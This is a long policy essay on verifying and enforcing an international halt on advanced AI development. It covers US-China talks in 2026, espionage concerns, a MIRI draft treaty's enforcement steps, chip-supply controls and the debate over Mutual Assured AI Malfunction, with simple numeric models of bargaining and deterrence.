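Daley also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating before negotiators harden their positions. The experts would agree on the test conditions in advance, disclose their funding, repeat each other's work and publish the range of uncertainty, while a panel that both sides trusted kept the sensitive methods secret. This would make it harder for opponents of a deal to invent a new technical doubt whenever agreement seemed close. An international group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley thinks an AI version would have to work in short cycles, and he expects his measures only to slow the vicious circle.

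### What inspectors would add to espionage

Whole-lab inspection, which Choussat and Khoja favour, would let inspectors read nearly everything rather than a filtered portion. They respond to the problem of secrecy by arguing that rival states can already steal most of what inspectors would see. If they are right, inspection would expose only the information that rivals could not already steal.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, gives this reply some support. The company attributes the strength of Chinese models partly to "distillation attacks", in which a developer collects many answers from another company's model and trains its own model to imitate them. But distillation copies what a model can do without showing how its developer trained it. Inspectors who read the training code would learn much more. They might also learn which data centres the intelligence services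 use, which distillation does not reveal.

The reply also depends on security staying poor. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt distillation and close the gaps in its export controls. If the government succeeded, spies would learn less, so inspections would reveal more that the other country didn't already know.

American companies have more to lose than Chinese ones if inspections reveal their secrets. Anthropic puts the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so Chinese engineers would probably learn more from mutual inspection. A complete halt would reduce this problem, because a training method loses most of its commercial value when nobody may use it. The method would still be valuable to a country that planned to cheat, or if the treaty collapsed.

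Fear of espionage would make it politically harder for an American president to propose letting Chinese officials read AI companies' code. In November 2026 the head of Nvidia resigned after reports about his relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that any company or national secrets had leaked, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

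### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials talked about AI several times in 2026, but not about inspecting each other's laboratories, as far as their public statements show. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks in September as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that week, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this agreement seventh.

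The American account calls the AI channel between the two countries the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which could easily mislead readers of the treaty drafts. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. His government therefore uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the dialogue doesn't commit either country to limiting ASI.

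Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could help future inspectors, who would need tests that both sides accepted. The incident channel's role was less clear. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says there that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

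After the summit, Bessent announced Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved. China's vaguer published account said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

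| Date | What happened | Force |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi agree that people must control nuclear weapons | Statement of principle |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Agreement to talk |
| 16 November 2026 | The US Commerce Department tightens China's access to advanced chips | Export restrictions under American law |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions | Statement of principle, with no published rules |

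The only entry with legal force is an export control that the United States imposed on China three days before the leaders met. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that it also covers chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Export controls suit a government that distrusts its rival because they need neither the rival's consent nor inspectors in its laboratories. They also give China a reason to hide the chips it gets, which would make it harder to obtain an honest declaration later.

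Trump's public position makes it unlikely that the United States would accept an inspectorate. At the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. That seems to rule out a world agency, but not necessarily a narrow deal with China, since he had agreed to the incident channel two months earlier.

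Chinese leaders speak more warmly about international rules. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. In Washington, Xi said that the two countries should use their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). He had also called during the summer for laws, technological monitoring and early-warning systems. But neither leader offered foreigners access to a Chinese laboratory in these statements, and Xi may well have meant monitoring by the Chinese state. Chinese companies also disclose little. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of the 13 top Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety test results.

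The summits show that both governments want to avoid misunderstandings about AI, but they are poor evidence that either would accept inspection, because neither has yet had to reveal anything it would rather hide. The two presidents are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Keeping ahead instead

American officials mostly present their country's lead in AI as an alternative to restraint. Bessent called American laboratories "our shield" against foreign AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026). He said they had to stay ahead through innovation, good policy and access to the best chips.

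Anthropic's May paper sets a target of 12 to 24 months for that lead by 2028. The company thinks tighter chip controls could achieve this. It cites estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It fears that a Chinese lead would make it easier to automate repression, and that a close race would discourage companies and governments in both countries from taking precautions.

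The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead. It would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but not to dismiss it. Four months later, its chief executive called for a worldwide slowdown, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed, according to Sputnik. The two positions are compatible if the United States secures its lead before the slowdown begins.

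A large American lead probably makes Washington more willing to talk. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China. But the lead could make Beijing less willing, because a treaty that froze everyone's progress would preserve an American advantage of a year or two, and the weaker side in a race usually has the stronger reason to keep going. American leaders would also have less reason to accept monitoring if they came to see their lead as decisive. An even race might make a treaty easier to sign, but it would be more dangerous if the talks failed.

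### The claim that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in the National Institute for Public Policy paper *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not obey it. They accuse China of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They also point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about and failed to punish, and to the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

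The Soviet biological programme shows that this fear is reasonable. But the examples also support inspection, because they show why a treaty shouldn't rely on trust. They are weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders intend. Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese plan to break an AI agreement, and a government that feared losing control of AI would have its own reasons to comply. The legal systems do differ, but that doesn't rule out American cheating. The secret purchase of chips for American spy agencies suggests that the United States, too, could have computing power it would rather not declare.

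Dodge and Hochberg reply that inspection can't work anyway. The same AI model can write a legal brief and help with a fraudulent email campaign, and an inspector would see no change in anything they could count. (An end note credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with writing most of this section.) Their argument is a strong objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a much weaker one to a limit on training, which inspectors would check by looking at chips, electricity and computer logs.

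They recommend denying China chips, software and expertise for as long as possible. That also depends on knowing where chips go, and they admit that many get past current enforcement. If American officials couldn't keep track of chips with inspectors in China, they would be unlikely to find it easier without them. But denial can slow China down even if some chips get through, whereas a treaty might fail completely if the chips it missed were enough for a covert project.

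### What a deal would have to divide

Even perfect inspection would not settle how the two countries should share the benefits of an agreement. Friedman thinks this is the central weakness of Plan A. The plan gives China access to published algorithms and time to catch up, which should appeal to Beijing but might be unacceptable to Washington. If a deal instead kept the United States far ahead, Beijing would see it as containment.

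A simple model shows when a shared danger can overcome this. Suppose advanced AI would bring benefits worth 100, and both governments expect a race to give the United States 60 and China 40. If the race also has a 15 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, it is worth 51 to the United States and 34 to China, or 85 in total. A deal that removed the danger would add 15 for them to share. If each country lost secrets worth 5 through inspection, 5 would remain, so both could be better off than in a race.

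If Washington is more optimistic and expects to get 75, while Beijing still expects 40, racing seems worth about 64 to Washington and 34 to Beijing. They would then need about 98 in total from a deal, but inspection takes up 10 of the 100 available, so no division of the remaining 90 satisfies both. If both put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent, they would need only about 80 in total and could agree again.

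Friedman is therefore right that a common danger doesn't settle a dispute about relative power, but a large enough danger can make a settlement possible. Plan A predicts that Chinese leaders will change their position when they understand what AGI could do. Friedman objects that those leaders might understand the risk and still prefer weaker AI that they control to an agreement that would expose sensitive research and limit the Party's power. In the model, these drawbacks would count against inspection, perhaps by enough to outweigh the danger.

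An alarmed American president can't simply order private laboratories to accept inspection, because Congress controls the money, owners can sue, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Plan A's own assessment of verification finds that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring is behind schedule or hasn't started. Plan A presents its proposal as a recommendation, not a forecast, and individual authors' estimates of the chance that it will happen range from 3 to 15 per cent. If it did happen, Plan A estimates a 48 per cent chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

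Friedman would begin with smaller obligations, such as requiring the two states to notify each other of certain activities and give inspectors limited access to declared civilian clusters. Each side could reverse its concessions if the other misbehaved. These obligations would be easier to accept because military sites would stay closed, but those sites are also the most obvious place to hide a covert project. The arrangement could therefore build habits of cooperation but could not verify a halt.

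### Unofficial talks

People who don't speak for their governments have done some of the groundwork for official talks. Since October 2019, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of discussions on AI and international security, and have published reports on the terms each side uses. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on these meetings.

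Xiao writes that many experts on both sides have similar worries about where AI is heading, including that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Xiao's proposals include better communication about major incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. Three months later, the two presidents agreed to the incident channel, and Bessent then announced the exchange on testing. The essays can't show that the unofficial talks caused this, since the governments had already agreed in May to start a dialogue. But they suggest that experts can prepare ideas that leaders later find useful.

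The Chinese authors are cautious about inspection, however. Sun expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities to be difficult in the near term, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects. If both governments come to regard advanced AI as a key strategic capability, they would be just as reluctant to open the laboratories and data centres that treaty inspectors would most need to see.

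### Promises by companies and appeals for rules

American companies have accepted more outside scrutiny than either government has. In September, six companies signed a White House accord that includes voluntary promises about auditors and internal controls. The accord also provides for board oversight, and the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). In December the White House said that the companies "will aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Missing that date would be embarrassing for a company but would not break the law.

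OpenAI went further in November by proposing agreed limits on AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global framework, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that international rules were overdue. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security from the same month. These appeals put some pressure on the two governments, but neither a company nor the secretary-general can let foreign inspectors into a classified American data centre or a Chinese one.

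## Enforcement against violators and states outside the treaty

When inspectors or spies find signs of a secret project, other governments have to stop it before it succeeds. The MIRI draft sets deadlines of hours or days for the first steps but leaves the timing of later steps to governments.

### From a complaint to a military strike

Suppose China suspects that a warehouse in another member country holds 10,000 undeclared H100s. Under the draft, any member can complain, and the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Executive Council can approve a challenge inspection. The government must then open the site within 24 hours, and until it does, foreign officials may watch the building and search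 anyone leaving it.

If the council voted immediately, inspectors could be inside on the sixth day. By then 10,000 chips could have finished two training runs at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about 2 per cent of a run of 10²⁶. An inspection could therefore interrupt a large run but might come too late to stop a small one. The inspectors might also find the chips but not the model, because a 500-gigabyte model file can be sent elsewhere in about an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Searching vehicles would not prevent that transfer.

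The council then decides whether the country broke the agreement. It can order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. Since it acts only by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft also sets no deadline for the votes.

The draft treaty allows any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence to take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, the member must try milder measures first. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack only afterwards, and an attacker with a seat on the council could veto any ruling against itself.

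The United States would therefore need China's consent to inspect a suspicious Chinese building, but not to bomb it. The drafters hope their short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. They are right that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself, but letting a suspected violator block inspections makes it more likely that other states will attack on weak evidence.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time | Could 10,000 H100s finish a 290-day run first? |
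|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Any member | A concern | 5 days | No |
| Challenge inspection | The United States and China together | Credible information | 24 hours after approval | Only if approval is slow or refused |
| Finding of a violation | The United States and China together | Inspection results or intelligence | No deadline | Possibly |
| Sanctions | Each government | A finding, or its own intelligence | Often years | Probably |
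| Loss of chip supplies | The treaty's technical body and exporting states | A violation or refusal to join | Years, as chips fail | Yes |
| Sabotage | One government | Credible evidence | Depends on preparation | Perhaps, after a delay |
| Military strike | One government | Credible evidence and a location | Hours to carry out, perhaps years to decide | Depends on the decision |

Sanctions are usually slow. Thirteen years passed between the exposure of the Natanz plant and the 2015 deal that limited Iran's uranium enrichment, and sanctions have not made North Korea give up its bombs. Cutting off new chips does little to a project that already has enough. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year, it would still have 73 per cent of them after three years.

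Sabotage can work faster, but it may not do enough damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, the worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A 290-day training run that lost 11 per cent of its chips at the start would take about five weeks longer.

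A missile can reach a data centre in less than an hour, but leaders may take far longer to order the strike. The United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow in June 2025, nearly 16 years after the plant was publicly exposed. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance what would justify an attack, but they would then have less time to discover a mistake.

### Squeezing states that never sign

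A country outside the treaty isn't bound by it, so the coalition would mainly try to deny it chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, which makes most of the processors, also dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at a comparable scale. The three companies that make the memory are South Korean and American. A coalition that included these suppliers' governments could keep new frontier chips from almost everyone else. In the worst case, it could halt production entirely, because only a handful of plants are involved.

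Under the MIRI draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, might not be able to sign as a state, but it already admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

MIRI would combine this pressure with rewards. Members could use the coalition's monitored computers for permitted work, and richer countries would help poorer ones pay for inspections. Countries that stayed out could face trade sanctions and bans on selling their AI services to members. Researchers who moved to such a country to do banned work would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet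 nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, is a precedent for this.

Chip controls don't remove the chips a country already has, so MIRI considers it vital that countries with large stocks join. Non-members could also keep improving their algorithms. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That seems reasonable if the state works alone with today's tools, but less so if it can copy AI systems that are capable researchers.

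China's chip industry is the biggest weakness in this plan. MIRI says that China is trying to copy each step of the supply chain but is making slow progress, and the estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 supports this. Such a small share is a severe handicap in a commercial race, but it matters much less under a halt, where the absolute number of chips counts. If Nvidia made the equivalent of ten million H100s in a year, 4 per cent of that would be 400,000, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week.

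If China stayed outside the treaty, the coalition could slow its progress but not cut off its chip supply, and China could also supply chips to other countries. If China joined, almost no other country could make advanced chips without the coalition's help, but inspectors would have to monitor a second supply chain. China could also leave more easily because it could make its own replacement chips.

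The draft treaty's withdrawal terms are meant to deter countries from leaving. A departing country must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. If it later seemed to be working towards superintelligence, other countries could still attack. But a country determined to race would probably refuse to give up its hardware first, and 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the first month of the notice period.

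### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists think rival states will restrain each other even if they never sign a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

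They argue that a superintelligence would threaten a rival state's survival because its builders might use it to dominate everyone else, or fail to control it and endanger everyone. A rival would therefore sabotage the project before it finished. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try. The three think great powers are already in this position, and compare it to the nuclear stalemate, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

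A state would start by spying on a rival, then secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it might openly attack a data centre or its power supply, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another beforehand, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what they are doing. They expect the standoff to provide extra time but not to last for decades.

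The threat works only if a state can see what its rival is building. Satellites can find a huge data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* objects that this is circular, because without inspections a state can't see the work it is threatening to punish, so the threat isn't credible. The state would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, which is much closer to blackmail.

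*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that security at most AI companies is lax enough for capable states to learn what they need. This is plausible for well-known companies, but it gives little reason to think states could monitor a data centre nobody has found. Relying on lax security also gives supporters of MAIM a strange reason to oppose good security. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter might recommend, because rivals could then watch and disrupt a project without using missiles. Weaker security would presumably make it easier for criminals to get in too.

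It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks gives the example of a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. But companies are approaching this gradually by handing more and more research to AI agents. A state could keep taking small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger, a nuclear attack.

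Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Small acts of sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far. This reply is convincing for sudden, obvious provocations but less so for gradual progress, because each side can honestly believe that its latest step was acceptable.

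Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how quickly a superintelligence could emerge. Abecassis worries that automated research might produce one within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier limit if necessary.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

A state could protect its project by burying it or dividing it among many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and bribed or blackmailed staff could still damage it from inside. These objections are strong for the world's largest supercomputer but much weaker for a site with 10,000 chips,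 which needs only about 2,000 square metres. MAIM is therefore better suited to an open race, in which a small project would fall behind, than to a complete halt, in which such a project might lead the world.

Developers can also recover from many attacks. They monitor training and regularly save copies of the model, so they can restore one from before the damage. Their chips may be of different makes and belong to different organisations, which makes them hard to destroy all at once. Abecassis reports that in the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but never stopped them. This is weak evidence, since war games reflect their designers' assumptions, but it fits what happened with Stuxnet.

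A threat to sabotage only a state's AI project may not deter that state. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by stopping as it would by being sabotaged. Suppose the project costs 5, success would be worth 100, and the state risks only its investment. If we ignore the danger of the AI itself, the state can expect to gain by trying unless sabotage has more than a 95 per cent chance of working. A rival with less reliable sabotage would have to threaten further punishment, and so a wider conflict, to deter it.

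Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping every project. It could slow a rival, make it spend money on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. A government that kept going despite repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. They add that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, such as a panicked attack based on poor intelligence. Having no plan wouldn't remove those dangers, but a government that promises to attack may feel obliged to do so on evidence it would otherwise ignore.

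Estimates by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, imply about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work if the United States is ahead. This is the product of three probabilities: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The inputs are personal judgements, but they illustrate how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is fairly likely.

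Abecassis would move the trigger earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Rivals could see these activities more easily and would have longer to respond. But they would be threatening to attack ordinary commercial activity unless states had first agreed to limit it. Such limits are much of what the treaty drafts propose.

### Demanding inspections by threat of force

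MIRI also relies on force, but within a treaty. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, in which former enemies unite against an urgent common threat. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understand the danger to accept limited military action as a last resort. Others on MIRI's team expect such leaders to go further and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of countries that refuse monitoring.

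If leaders believed that a foreign data centre might kill everyone, they would have a strong reason to make such a threat. The history of nuclear weapons suggests they might still not carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. MIRI can reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be far more dangerous than another nuclear power, but that will persuade only leaders who are far more certain of that danger than most experts are today.

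Force can make a state accept inspections but may not keep it cooperating. Iraq accepted intrusive inspections because it was defeated in 1991, but it later obstructed them. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

The governments most likely to need threatening would also be the least convinced of the danger. A leader who expected superintelligence to bring prosperity or security would probably see the demand as an attempt to keep the country weak, and might respond by hiding the project better, as Iraq did after Osirak. MIRI's plan would therefore require a coalition that is convinced of the danger and strong enough to coerce governments that aren't.

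### When the suspect has nuclear weapons

The United States and China are the countries most able to run a dangerous secret project, and both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, which Delaney gives as a reason to doubt that China would strike American data centres. The treaty's promise not to retaliate would do little to reassure an attacker, because a government that had already broken the treaty would be unlikely to keep that promise.

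Suppose intelligence has a 50 per cent chance of being right about a secret project, and that a real project would have a 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction. If an attack had a 60 per cent chance of permanently stopping it, attacking would reduce the risk of extinction by

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

For a leader who considers nuclear war half as bad as extinction, the attack does more harm than good if it raises the chance of nuclear war by more than 12 percentage points. If the project's chance of causing extinction is only 2 per cent, that limit falls to 1.2 points. Two governments with the same satellite pictures could reach opposite decisions because they disagreed about how likely the project was to cause extinction, and the government under attack would probably consider the attack unprovoked.

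The calculation also assumes that the attack would stop the project permanently. If the suspect had copied its models or hidden more chips elsewhere, the attackers would risk nuclear war only to delay the project. They would therefore have good reason to start with sabotage, which is easier to deny and less likely to kill anyone. But AI data centres may also serve the armed forces, so even a cyberattack could look like the start of a war.

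A safer approach would be to agree, before any crisis, on ways to disable chips. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's declared clusters. The switches would make it harder for either country to leave the treaty and race with those clusters, though their armed forces might object to giving a rival that power. They would not work against a secret data centre whose chips lacked them.

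If a nuclear power refused inspection and sabotage failed, other governments might have to choose between tolerating its project, attacking it and restarting their own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that had kept its researchers and data centres ready could restart quickly, but those preparations would also make its rivals suspect it of planning to cheat.
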